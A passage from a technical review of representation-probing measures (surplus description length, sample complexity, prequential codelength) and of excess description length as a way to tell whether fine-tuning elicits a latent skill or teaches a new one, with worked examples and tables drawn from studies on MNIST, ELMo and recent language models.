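Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on MNIST handwritten digits, using probes with two hidden layers. They compared three representations: the raw pixels, features from a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and the code of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. The autoencoder's code has eight numbers per image, compared with 784 for each of the other two. The target loss was 0.1, and the paper gives code lengths in nats.

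| Labels | Measure | CIFAR-10 features | Raw pixels | Autoencoder code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Validation loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Codelength | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 60 | SDL | over 117 | over 141 | over 88 |
| 60 | Sample complexity | over 60 | over 60 | over 60 |
| 31,936 | Validation loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Codelength | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | SDL | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
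| 31,936 | Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

The autoencoder's code has the lowest loss and the shortest codelength with 60 labels, but the CIFAR-10 features are clearly best on both measures with 31,936. This is probably because a probe can learn quickly from the code's eight numbers, but those numbers leave out details that it needs for the hardest digits.

At 60 labels, all three probes still have a loss above the target, so we have only a lower bound on each representation's SDL. Each bound is the codelength minus 0.1 × 60 = 6 nats, so the bounds have the same order as the codelengths. Ranking the representations by these bounds would therefore make the mistake that SDL is meant to prevent.

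Even the larger dataset doesn't show whether the pixels or the autoencoder has the lower SDL. The pixels have an SDL of 1,837, while the autoencoder's is only known to be above 1,705. If the autoencoder probe's loss stayed at 0.13, about 4,400 more labels would take its SDL past that of the pixels. The pixels already do better on sample complexity, because their probe reached the target loss and the autoencoder's did not.

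The sample complexities are approximate because Whitney and colleagues trained probes at 20 dataset sizes, each about 1.57 times the previous one, and reported the first size at which the loss was below the target. The true figure for the CIFAR-10 features could be anywhere from about 2,170 to 3,395.

Reversals also occur among larger image networks. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, trained linear probes on 169 networks that had learned from images without class labels. With all of ImageNet's training labels, probes on two of the networks, SwAV and MSN, were 76 and 74 per cent accurate respectively. With three labelled images per class, the accuracies were 37 per cent for SwAV and 63 per cent for MSN. They also divided the networks into five categories by architecture and training data. In every category, the network that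 was best with all the labels was different from the one that was best with three per class.

They trace much of this to a trade-off between two sources of error. One is the error of the best possible linear probe, which resembles V-information, and the other comes from training the probe on limited data. Longer vectors tend to reduce the first and increase the second. In one network, cutting the vector from 1,536 numbers to 384 lowered accuracy with all the labels only from 77.3 to 77.0 per cent, but raised accuracy with three labels per class from 49.6 to 57.9 per cent. This supports the explanation above for the autoencoder's early lead.

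### Reversals in language models

Whitney and colleagues also probed ELMo's three layers for part of speech. They used the same task and probe as Voita and Titov, and set the target loss to 0.1.

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Validation loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | SDL | over 479 | over 529 | over 562 |
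| 474,838 | Validation loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | SDL | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | Sample complexity | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest codelength at 461 labels and by far the longest at 474,838. Its vectors don't reflect context, so a probe can quickly learn the usual tags of common words but can't tell when a word is used in an unusual way. SDL again has only lower bounds at 461 labels. Layer 0 has the lowest bound, although its eventual SDL is at least 15 times that of layer 1.

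According to the formula, the SDL bounds at 461 labels should be 46 nats below the codelengths. They are much further below, which suggests that the two sets of figures come from different calculations. This doesn't affect the reversal, which is in the codelengths.

The reversal is real but has limited relevance to ordinary part-of-speech probing, because the 461-word dataset is only about 20 sentences, roughly half the size of the first block in Voita and Titov's schedule. Their full-data codelengths also favour layer 1. Validation loss favours layer 1 at both sizes in the table, though by only 0.01 at 461 labels, so for ELMo only the codelength ranking changes with dataset size.

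The problem also matters elsewhere because small datasets are common. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) probed the language model Gemma-2-9B for 113 concepts, using between 2 and 1,024 training examples. They tested whether sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at once, would help when labels were scarce. If they had, the result would have been a reversal like those above, with the re-expressed activations ahead on few labels and the original ones ahead on many.

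Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding probes on these features to five standard kinds of probe gave no average improvement at any training size, although the features helped on some individual datasets. They measured how well probes ranked positive examples above negative ones, not codelength, so they could have missed differences in the probes' confidence. Still, their result is a reason to check for a reversal instead of assuming that one will occur.

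### Choosing the target

The target can change the ranking, as the number of labels can. In the parity example, with a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy's SDL is zero because it meets the target from the start, while the raw input's SDL is about 50 bits. With a target of 0.1 bits, the noisy copy's SDL is infinite and the raw input's is about 90 bits. On MNIST with 60 labels, the autoencoder's probe reaches a loss of 0.70, while the probe on CIFAR-10 features is still at 0.88, so the autoencoder would need the fewest labels for a target of 0.70.

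Whitney and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the researcher has to state what counts as success. Their argument is convincing when the application sets the standard, as in their example of an object detector that has to be right on 80 per cent of video frames, where labels are expensive. The best representation is then the one that reaches 80 per cent with the fewest labels, regardless of how many it would need to reach 95 per cent.

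There is usually no standard for setting the target loss when probing a model for a concept. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs with all the labels and using its validation loss as the target. In a blog post about the work, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) add a small allowance to that loss for estimation error.

This shows that some model can reach the target loss from the inputs, but not that the chosen probe can reach it from a given representation. A large model trained on whole sentences might reach a loss that no linear probe on a single layer could match. SDL would then be infinite for every layer, so the benchmark would not rank them.

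An unreachable target is also hard to recognise. If the target for A and B were 0.10 bits and their losses stayed at 0.20, the measured SDL after 1,000 labels would be 230 bits for A and 355 for B, and each further label would add 0.10 bits to both. The measurements would be the same if the probes could reach the target with more labels. Either way, the researcher can report only that SDL is above the measured value.

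Reporting results at several target losses would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of target. Sample complexity at every target is the learning curve with its axes swapped, so publishing the curve lets readers choose their own target. Whitney and colleagues also accept that fixing the number of labels is sometimes right. If a researcher will only ever have one set of labels, validation loss on that set may be the appropriate measure.

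### What the estimates assume

SDL is a sum over infinitely many dataset sizes, so an estimate has to stop at a finite size. Whitney and colleagues assume that more labels never increase a probe's expected loss, so the remaining terms are zero once the loss reaches the target.

Learning curves do not always behave this way. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured curves for 24 learning methods on tabular data and found that about 14 per cent were significantly ill-behaved. They call a curve ill-behaved if it rises at some point or does not show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 5.3 per cent for logistic regression, a common linear probe, and 27.9 per cent for neural networks with hidden layers.

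These figures overstate the problem for SDL, since a curve without diminishing returns may still keep falling as the training set grows. Neural representations may also behave differently from tabular data. But a researcher can check the assumption with little extra compute by training a few more probes on larger training sets after the loss first reaches the target.

Whitney and colleagues' algorithm labels an estimate tight only if the measured loss has fallen to half the target, which allows for error in the measured loss. Otherwise, it labels the estimate a lower bound. The published tables apparently use a looser rule, under which a representation succeeds once its loss reaches the target itself. Under the algorithm's rule, with a threshold of 0.05, the SDL figures for the raw pixels and for ELMo's layers 1 and 2 would all be lower bounds.

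They also prove a bound on the estimation error, but it is too loose for ordinary experiments. With losses between 0 and 1, dataset sizes up to 1,000 and eight repetitions, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 814, even though SDL cannot exceed 1,000.

Whitney and colleagues concede that all these measures depend on the probing algorithm, including the probe's architecture and training settings. Fixing the target doesn't remove this dependence. For parity, the raw input's SDL is finite for a learner that solves equations but infinite for a linear probe if the target is below 1 bit. They suggest combining several probes, for instance with the switching that Blier and Ollivier used.

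*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) developed such a method for codelength. It trains several probes at once and predicts each label with a weighted average of their outputs, giving more weight to probes that have predicted well so far. The weights can shift as labels accumulate, so a simple probe can have the most weight early and a deeper one later.

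Li and colleagues compared six image networks on 19 tasks and found that the ranking depended on the probe. A ResNet-50 trained with class labels came third with linear probes, fifth with the best of several deeper probes and sixth by their combined codelength. None of the gaps among the bottom four networks was statistically significant, so these changes of rank are weak evidence that any one network is better than another. They do show that a ranking from one kind of probe may not hold with another.

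The combined score is still a codelength up to a fixed number of labels. A researcher could apply a target loss to the combined predictions to get an SDL that depends less on any one probe, but would still have to choose the set of probes.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) criticise SDL for needing effectively unlimited data and knowledge of the lowest achievable loss. They define SDL with that loss as the target, so their criticism applies less to the version with a chosen ε, which needs only enough labels for the probe to reach ε. But choosing a reachable ε still requires some idea of how low the loss can go. Their alternative, excess description length (EDL), avoids this requirement by using the trained model's test loss.

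## Excess description length: whether fine-tuning brings out a skill or teaches it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. If a language model then does better at the task, fine-tuning may have elicited a skill the model already had but didn't show, or it may have taught the model a new one. Donoway and colleagues developed excess description length (EDL) to help tell these cases apart. It measures how many bits of generally useful information a model absorbs from its training labels.

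Ordinary test scores do not distinguish bringing out a skill from teaching it. A model that can multiply but doesn't recognise what a question requires may score as badly before fine-tuning as a model that can't multiply at all, and both improve with more examples. The distinction matters for safety because someone with few examples and little computing power might bring out a dangerous skill that a model already has, while teaching the skill from scratch would take much more data.

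Whether fine-tuning brings out a skill or teaches it is the earlier question about probes, applied to a whole model. A latent skill is one that is easy to extract. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning can also change the representations, because it may update every weight in the model or a small set of added weights.

### Computing the bits absorbed

EDL is the prequential codelength of the training labels minus the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new labels:

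EDL = codelength − n × L_test

Here n is the number of training labels, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same distribution. Alice encodes the first labels using the original model's predictions instead of uniform guessing. She and Bob then update the model after each batch, without retraining it from scratch. The codelength is therefore the total training loss during the first pass through the data, which is easy to record. Further passes require no more bits because Bob already has the labels. L_test is measured after the last pass.

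For representations A and B from the earlier example, the final loss is 0.20 bits per label, so encoding 1,000 new labels would take 200 bits. The EDL is 330 − 200 = 130 bits for A and 455 − 200 = 255 bits for B. The probe has to absorb about half as many bits for A, where the concept is easier to learn.

These EDL values equal the model costs calculated earlier because the final probe in the example has the same loss on old and new labels. The two measures differ when a probe memorises its training labels, which raises the model cost but leaves EDL unchanged as long as the test loss stays the same.

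A low EDL can also mean that the model has learned very little. The table shows what a researcher would find after stopping at different points in the same example.

| Training labels | A: test loss | A: EDL | A: EDL per label | B: test loss | B: EDL | B: EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 55 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 130 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 255 | 0.64 |
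| 1,000 | 0.20 | 130 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 255 | 0.26 |

With 100 or 200 labels, B has the lower EDL even though its concept is harder to extract. A representation with no information about the concept would have an EDL of zero. Donoway and colleagues therefore say that a lower EDL indicates that fewer examples were needed to reach a given test performance. Comparing EDLs without checking that the final losses are similar could reverse the ranking.

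Like codelength, EDL depends on the training method. Suppose a model trained with a low learning rate averages 0.50 bits per label on its first pass through 1,000 labels, and later passes bring its test loss down to 0.20. Its EDL is 500 − 200 = 300 bits, more than twice A's, although a higher learning rate might have reached the same loss from the same labels with a much lower EDL. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, since training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. Using the same method for every model makes comparisons fairer, but one learning rate may suit some models better than others.

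### How EDL relates to surplus description length

Surplus description length (SDL) measures loss above a target, while EDL measures it above the loss that the model actually reached. Donoway and colleagues define SDL with L*, the lowest expected loss that any setting of the model's weights could reach, as the target. The relation is then

EDL = SDL + n(L* − L_test)

The final model's expected loss cannot be below L*, so expected EDL never exceeds expected SDL. If the lowest possible loss for A were 0.15 bits per label, its SDL after 1,000 labels would be 330 − 150 = 180 bits, compared with an EDL of 130 bits.

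The SDL in this formula differs from Whitney and colleagues' definition in two ways: it stops after n labels, and it doesn't replace negative terms with zero. The second difference has no effect on expected losses when the target is L*, because they cannot fall below it, but it matters for a higher target. With a target of 0.25 bits, A's SDL was 110 bits under the original definition. Without the replacement rule, each of the last 600 labels would subtract 0.05 bits, reducing the SDL to 80 bits.

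Donoway and colleagues prove that if the final loss approaches L* as the data grow, the difference between EDL and SDL per label goes to zero, though the total difference may not. In a well-behaved statistical model with k parameters trained on n labels, the final loss is typically about k/(2n) nats above the minimum. Multiplying by n gives a total difference of about k/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per parameter, however many labels there are.

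### When EDL is negative

Expected EDL cannot be negative if no training update raises the model's expected loss on new examples. When Alice encodes a label, the model has not yet trained on it, so the label's expected code length is the model's current expected loss on new examples. If no update raises that loss, the final model's expected loss is no higher than at any earlier step, so each label adds zero or more to expected EDL.

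This condition usually holds if updates are small enough or training stops before the model overfits. It can fail if the learning rate is large or training goes on too long. If A's probe overfitted in later passes and its test loss rose to 0.40 bits, its EDL would be 330 − 400 = −70 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret a negative expected EDL as a sign that training has made the model worse at generalising.

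Violating the condition can also make EDL too high. If a model's early predictions are overfitted but it later recovers, the extra bits from those predictions, which cause the catch-up phenomenon, count towards EDL even though they only measure how bad the predictions were.

A single measured EDL may be negative by chance even when the condition holds, because both the codelength and the test loss vary with the examples drawn. Suppose the loss on each label has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. With 1,000 training labels and 1,000 test labels, the standard error of EDL is about 22 bits, small enough to distinguish 130 from 255. With 100,000 training labels and the same test set, A's true EDL would still be 130, but the standard error would be about 1,600 bits because the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by n. Large training sets therefore need large test sets, and researchers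 should repeat the measurement with different samples.

### Toy models of what a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL measures. In one, the labels are random. If they are fair coin flips and the model always gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, encoding 1,000 training labels takes 1,000 bits, and encoding 1,000 new ones would take the same. The EDL is zero because nothing the model could learn would help it predict new labels.

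They argue that excess description length (EDL) stays near zero even if the model memorises the labels, but this is true only if memorising does little harm to its other predictions. A model that became overconfident and had a test loss of 1.5 bits would have an EDL of about −500 bits. Control tasks can have a positive EDL because their memorised labels help when a word recurs.

A single example can be enough to identify the rule a task follows. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer takes 3 bits to encode and rules out the other seven rules. If the remaining rule predicts every later answer with certainty, the test loss is zero and the EDL is 3 bits. Those 3 bits improve the model's predictions on every future question. For instance, a task might require answering "What is 2 + 2?" with "4",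 "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If the model can already add, one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the task requires.

On average, a label with two possible values can't provide more than 1 bit about the rule, because mutual information cannot exceed the label's entropy. The accompanying claim that such a label can provide many bits is true only of particular labels. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule. But "yes" has a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so the label provides about 0.011 bits on average.

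Skills that apply only to rare inputs have little effect on EDL. A rule that saves 2 bits on 1 per cent of inputs lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits. A model could therefore become much better at a rare but important kind of question while its EDL barely changed. To detect this, a researcher would have to measure EDL on those questions separately.

Some tasks consist of many separate concepts, each of which the model must see at least once. Let K be the number of equally common concepts, and let Δ be the number of bits that knowing a concept saves on each example of it. After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

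EDL = Δ[K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)]

EDL per example rises at first, as the examples cover more concepts. It peaks at about 0.30Δ when n is 1.79 times K and about 83 per cent of the concepts have been covered. After that, most examples repeat concepts already covered, so total EDL levels off at KΔ and EDL per example falls. With 1,000 concepts worth 1 bit each, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 100 examples, 0.30 after 1,790 and 0.10 after 10,000.

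Learning the format of an answer can hide this pattern. Suppose 2 bits of a model's loss come from not knowing to begin each answer with "The answer is", and 4 bits come from lacking the skill. The 2 bits disappear steadily over 10 examples, and the 4 bits over 1,000. EDL per example is then about 1.0 bit after 10 examples, falls to 0.3 after 70, and rises to 2.0 after 1,000. A researcher who stopped at 70 would see only the fall, which looks like elicitation.

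Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. Another option is to teach the model the format beforehand, for instance with a few examples in the prompt.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

These models suggest a test based on how EDL per example changes with dataset size. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall steadily when fine-tuning elicits a skill, because most of the improvement comes from the first examples. When fine-tuning teaches a skill, they expect it to rise at first, while the model is still acquiring the parts it needs. In the table above, A fits the pattern they expect for elicitation and B fits the one for teaching.

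The two patterns may differ only in scale, however. Under the formula for separate concepts, a task with 5 concepts peaks after about 9 examples and one with 1,000 concepts after about 1,790. An experiment whose smallest dataset had 10 examples would show a steady fall for the first task and an early rise for the second, although the model learns both in the same way. A steady fall is therefore evidence that the model needed few examples, but it does not establish that the model already had the skill, because an easy new skill could produce the same result.

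Donoway and colleagues announce a companion study with experiments. *Bits That Count* (2026) appears to be that study, since it uses EDL for the same purpose and reports matching results. According to their preview, the experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic and reasoning. *Bits That Count* also lists reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

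The preview measures EDL per token, the unit of text a language model processes, and reports the predicted patterns across these models and tasks. *Bits That Count* adds that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. When the researchers randomly permuted the labels, EDL fell almost to zero, so the measured bits were not merely a by-product of training.

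In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured EDL on the target task. This training changed the scaling pattern from the one for teaching to the one for elicitation. The amount of information at which small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

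In this experiment, the researchers knew what the model had learned beforehand because they had taught it themselves. This avoided the circularity of inferring that a skill was latent only because the model learned it quickly. The result is good evidence that relevant prior knowledge lowers EDL, but weaker evidence that a low EDL always indicates such knowledge, since the task might simply be easy. A model that already knows part of a skill, such as most of the steps in a calculation, might have an intermediate EDL, so EDL seems better suited to measuring how much a model still had to learn than to sorting skills into latent and newly taught.

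*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) approaches the question by counting trained parameters instead of label bits. It measures how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one can be closed by training only some randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits. This supports the claim that a large improvement can require little information, and the evidence doesn't depend on how quickly the model learned during its first pass through the data.

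### Bits per trainable parameter

The experiments also tested whether EDL can predict when a small adapter will fall short of full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Donoway and colleagues report that performance falls significantly once EDL passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, the threshold would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

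Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, give an independent estimate of how much an adapter can store. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. A sequence therefore contained 704 bits, and any reduction in its codelength had to come from memorisation. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. They followed the method of *How much can language models memorize?*, which estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

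The threshold for teaching is close enough to these capacities that an adapter might be running out of capacity. The threshold for elicitation is 20 to 340 times lower, so lack of capacity alone seems unlikely to explain it. Adapters also store details of their training examples that don't help with new ones, and EDL does not count these details. Alternatively, an adapter may need a certain number of adjustable weights to reach a latent skill, however few bits it has to absorb. Dividing a small EDL by that number would give a low threshold even if the adapter had plenty of unused capacity. Donoway and colleagues leave open the reason for the thresholds.

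A threshold per parameter may also depend on which part of the model the adapter changes. Tan and colleagues compared two adapters of nearly equal size on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The one that changed the multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately, stored 2.27 bits per parameter. The one that changed the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 0.53.

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measure information in the adapter instead of the labels. They train an adapter, compress it to various sizes, and find the smallest file that keeps 90 per cent of the improvement in held-out loss. They call the file's size per adapter weight the behavioral rate. Unlike EDL, this rate depends on the compression method, so a better method might produce a smaller file.

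One of their experiments shows how a net measure such as EDL can hide useful changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent. Compressing the adapter raised it to 82.9 per cent, above the original model's score, so training had added something useful along with the damage. EDL includes only the final model's overall test loss, in which helpful and harmful changes can cancel out.

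David and colleagues also found that the number of bits needed depends on the model as well as the data. They compared three training sets on seven models. For six of the models, the improvement that took the fewest bits to store was in XBRL tagging, which labels items in financial reports, but for Qwen2.5-7B it was in mathematics. This agrees with the idea behind EDL that the number of bits needed to learn a task depends on what the model can already do.

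It is harder to predict whether prior skill will raise or lower the information needed. Keeping 90 per cent of the improvement in mathematics took 0.41 bits per adapter weight for Qwen2.5-7B but 1.03 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics. This suggests that prior skill does not always reduce the information needed. The comparison does not contradict the EDL results, because the behavioral rate measures the information needed to keep a fixed share of the improvement, whatever its size. A specialised model might have less left to learn but need more precise changes to learn it.

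## Where codelength and accuracy rank layers, models and tasks differently

Accuracy is simpler to compute than codelength, so codelength is worth computing mainly where the two give different rankings. Two sets of published scores are detailed enough to count how often that happens. One is from Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo. The other is from *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021), which compares BERT with two related language models, XLNet and ELECTRA. Both studies used the online code, also called the prequential code.

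| What is compared | Pairs | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Real tags with random tags, on ELMo's three layers with ten probes | 30 | 8 |
| ELMo's layers with each other, for real tags, with the same ten probes | 30 | 0 |
| ELMo's layers with each other and with random layers, on seven tasks | 63 | 2 |
| BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA with each other, on five tasks | 15 | 2 |
| Seven tasks with each other, on ELMo's layer 1 | 21 | 4 |

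These counts are calculated from the scores in the two studies' tables, and neither study reports them. Pairs that share a layer or a task are not independent, so the counts describe these experiments and don't estimate a general rate. The fourth row uses F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The last two rows use compression.

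Accuracy and codelength almost always ranked two layers or two models the same way, but they differed more often on which of two sets of labels was easier. The models tested all date from 2020 or earlier. Current language models have longer vectors, which a probe overfits more easily when there are few labels, so the two measures may differ more often on current models.

### Labels that a probe can memorise

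The eight disagreements in the first row come from the tagging control task. Voita and Titov drew the random tags for this task with the same frequencies as the real ones. The table gives the results for their standard probe, with real tags first.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

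At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags take 75 per cent more bits to send. The variational probe showed the same pattern, because layer 0's vectors ignore context. But the probe has to learn each word's random tag separately, and the online code includes the bits Alice sends before Bob's probe has seen the word. Real tags follow patterns that many words share, so the probe needs fewer labels to learn them.

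Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong here, which is fair if the question is which labels are easier to learn. But accuracy correctly shows that the random tag is easier to predict from a layer 0 vector once the probe has been trained on enough words. The order of the codelengths might reverse with a much larger corpus. Words the probe had already been trained on would take almost no bits under the random tags, while words with several possible real tags would keep adding to the codelength of the real tags.

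They repeated the comparison with the ten probe sizes they had used to test the variational code. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them. The two exceptions were the probes with 50 units, which were probably too small to memorise enough words. The online code was 1.7 to 2.7 times as long for the random tags across all ten probes.

The size of the gap still depends on the probe. At layer 0, the code for real tags stayed between 163 and 173 kbits across probes, while the code for random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kbits.

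The same problem appears in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which tracks the selectivity of probes on two language models through training. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint in both models for dependency length and dependency depth, two properties of a sentence's grammatical tree. These properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so a probe could predict labels fixed by word type more easily. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the trend was informative despite the uninformative sign.

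The control scores in that study hardly changed during training. For many tasks, selectivity was therefore roughly the ordinary score minus a constant, and the two would rank the checkpoints almost identically. Subtracting a control corrects the level of a score, which matters when comparing tasks, but it may add little when comparing checkpoints on one task.

Memorising helps a probe only if items from the training data recur in the test data. For tasks about short word sequences, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* puts different sequences in the training and test sets, and the control probe does worse than predicting the average. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of psycholinguistic properties of words, tests its probes on held-out data from a sample of 4,000 words. Its control shuffles the values among the words, so memorising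 one word's shuffled value should not help with another. Where the research question allows it, keeping the test words separate from the training words is a simpler way to deal with memorisation than codelength.

### Accuracy near its ceiling

For real tags, layers 1 and 2 of ELMo both support accuracies above 97 per cent, and which layer scores higher depends on the random seed. On Voita and Titov's test set of 56,684 words, layer 1 led by 0.17 points (about 96 words) with one seed, and layer 2 led by 0.10 points (about 57 words) with another. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart across five seeds.

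Codelength reflects the probe's confidence and speed of learning, but it also uses far more labels than accuracy does. The ten probes used to compute each codelength are together scored on almost all of the 950,000 training words, and the last block alone has more than eight times as many words as the test set. Part of codelength's stability therefore comes from averaging over more data. Averaging accuracy over several seeds, or over more test words, would give it some of the same stability.

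The results for the ten probe sizes suggest that this would have worked. With every probe, layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and a shorter online code, by 19 to 24 kbits. The single-seed reversal occurred with the standard probe, which had the smallest accuracy gap of the ten. Here accuracy ranked the layers in the same order as codelength, but with more noise.

### Trained and untrained networks

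Voita and Titov also used the online code to compare ELMo with the copy whose contextual layers had random weights. The seven tasks were to identify:

- a word's part of speech
- the type of a phrase (constituents)
- the grammatical relation between two words (dependencies)
- the type of a named entity
- the role a phrase plays in relation to a verb (semantic roles)
- whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference)
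- the relation between two nouns, such as instrument and user (relations)

The table gives the results for layer 1, with the trained network first. The last three columns show the random network's figure divided by the trained network's. The first of these uses the percentage of errors, and the other two use codelength.

| Task | Accuracy | Online code (kbits) | Variational code (kbits) | Error ratio | Online ratio | Variational ratio |
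|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 209 / 273 | 1.95 | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Constituents | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 603 / 877 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 80 / 103 | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 27 / 34 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 228 / 306 | 1.93 | 1.72 | 1.34 |
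| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| Relations | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.21 |

Voita and Titov argue that codelength substantially favours trained networks over random ones and that accuracy does not. Their figures support this only weakly. The trained network has higher accuracy and a shorter online code on every task at both layers. The accuracy gap also looks small partly because accuracy counts correct answers rather than errors. The random network's probe makes 1.95 times as many tagging errors as the trained network's, while its online code is 1.53 times as long. The error ratio is larger than the online codelength ratio on four tasks, the same on one and smaller on two.

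They also conclude that context helps the random network at most half as much as the trained one. For tagging, compression rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 with the random layers and 58.8 with the trained ones, so the random network gets 41 per cent of the trained network's gain. Its share is 62 per cent when measured in bits saved, since the code falls from 462 kbits to 294 with the random layers and 192 with the trained ones, and 68 per cent when measured in accuracy. Compression divides by the codelength, so it exaggerates differences between codes that are already short. The conclusion that the random network gets at most half the gain therefore depends on using compression as the measure.

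### Where the two codes disagree

Voita and Titov report that the variational and online codes agree, and Fayyaz and colleagues relied on this when they computed only the online code. The two codes do order the layers the same way in the control experiment, but in the seven-task experiment they order six of the 63 pairs differently. Accuracy disagrees with the online code on only two pairs and with the variational code on only four.

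| Comparison | Accuracy | Online code (kbits) | Variational code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities: layer 1 / layer 2 | 95.0 / 95.3 | 27 / 26 | 27 / 30 |
| Relations: layer 1 / layer 2 | 75.2 / 77.0 | 8.8 / 8.6 | 8.0 / 8.4 |
| Coreference: trained layer 2 / random layer 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 55 / 65 | 56.8 / 54.3 |
| Coreference: layer 0 / random layer 1 | 89.9 / 90.7 | 60 / 65 | 57.4 / 54.5 |

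Each of the coreference rows stands for two pairs, because the two random layers have almost identical scores.

The third row is the most surprising, since the variational code is shorter for random weights than for trained ones. The probe used for the variational code probably failed to make good use of the trained layer. It is a different kind of probe from the standard ones that produced the accuracies in the table, and it is trained with a different objective. On coreference, it was 90.29 per cent accurate with the trained layer 2 and 90.45 per cent with the random one, so its accuracy and codelength both favour the random layer.

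The same check resolves most of the other disagreements between the variational code and accuracy. For named entities, the variational probe was about equally accurate on both layers (94.95 and 94.93 per cent), so accuracy barely separates them. When the accuracies come from the variational probes themselves, codelength and accuracy rank only one of the 63 pairs in opposite orders (layers 1 and 2 on relations), so changing the probe altered more rankings than changing from accuracy to codelength did.

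The size of the gap between trained and random networks also depends on the code. The variational code gives a smaller ratio than the online code in every row of the table comparing the two networks, and also at layer 2. For coreference at layer 1, the random network's codelength is 27 per cent longer than the trained network's with the online code, but 8 per cent longer with the variational code. A ratio from one code therefore can't be used to predict the ratio from the other.

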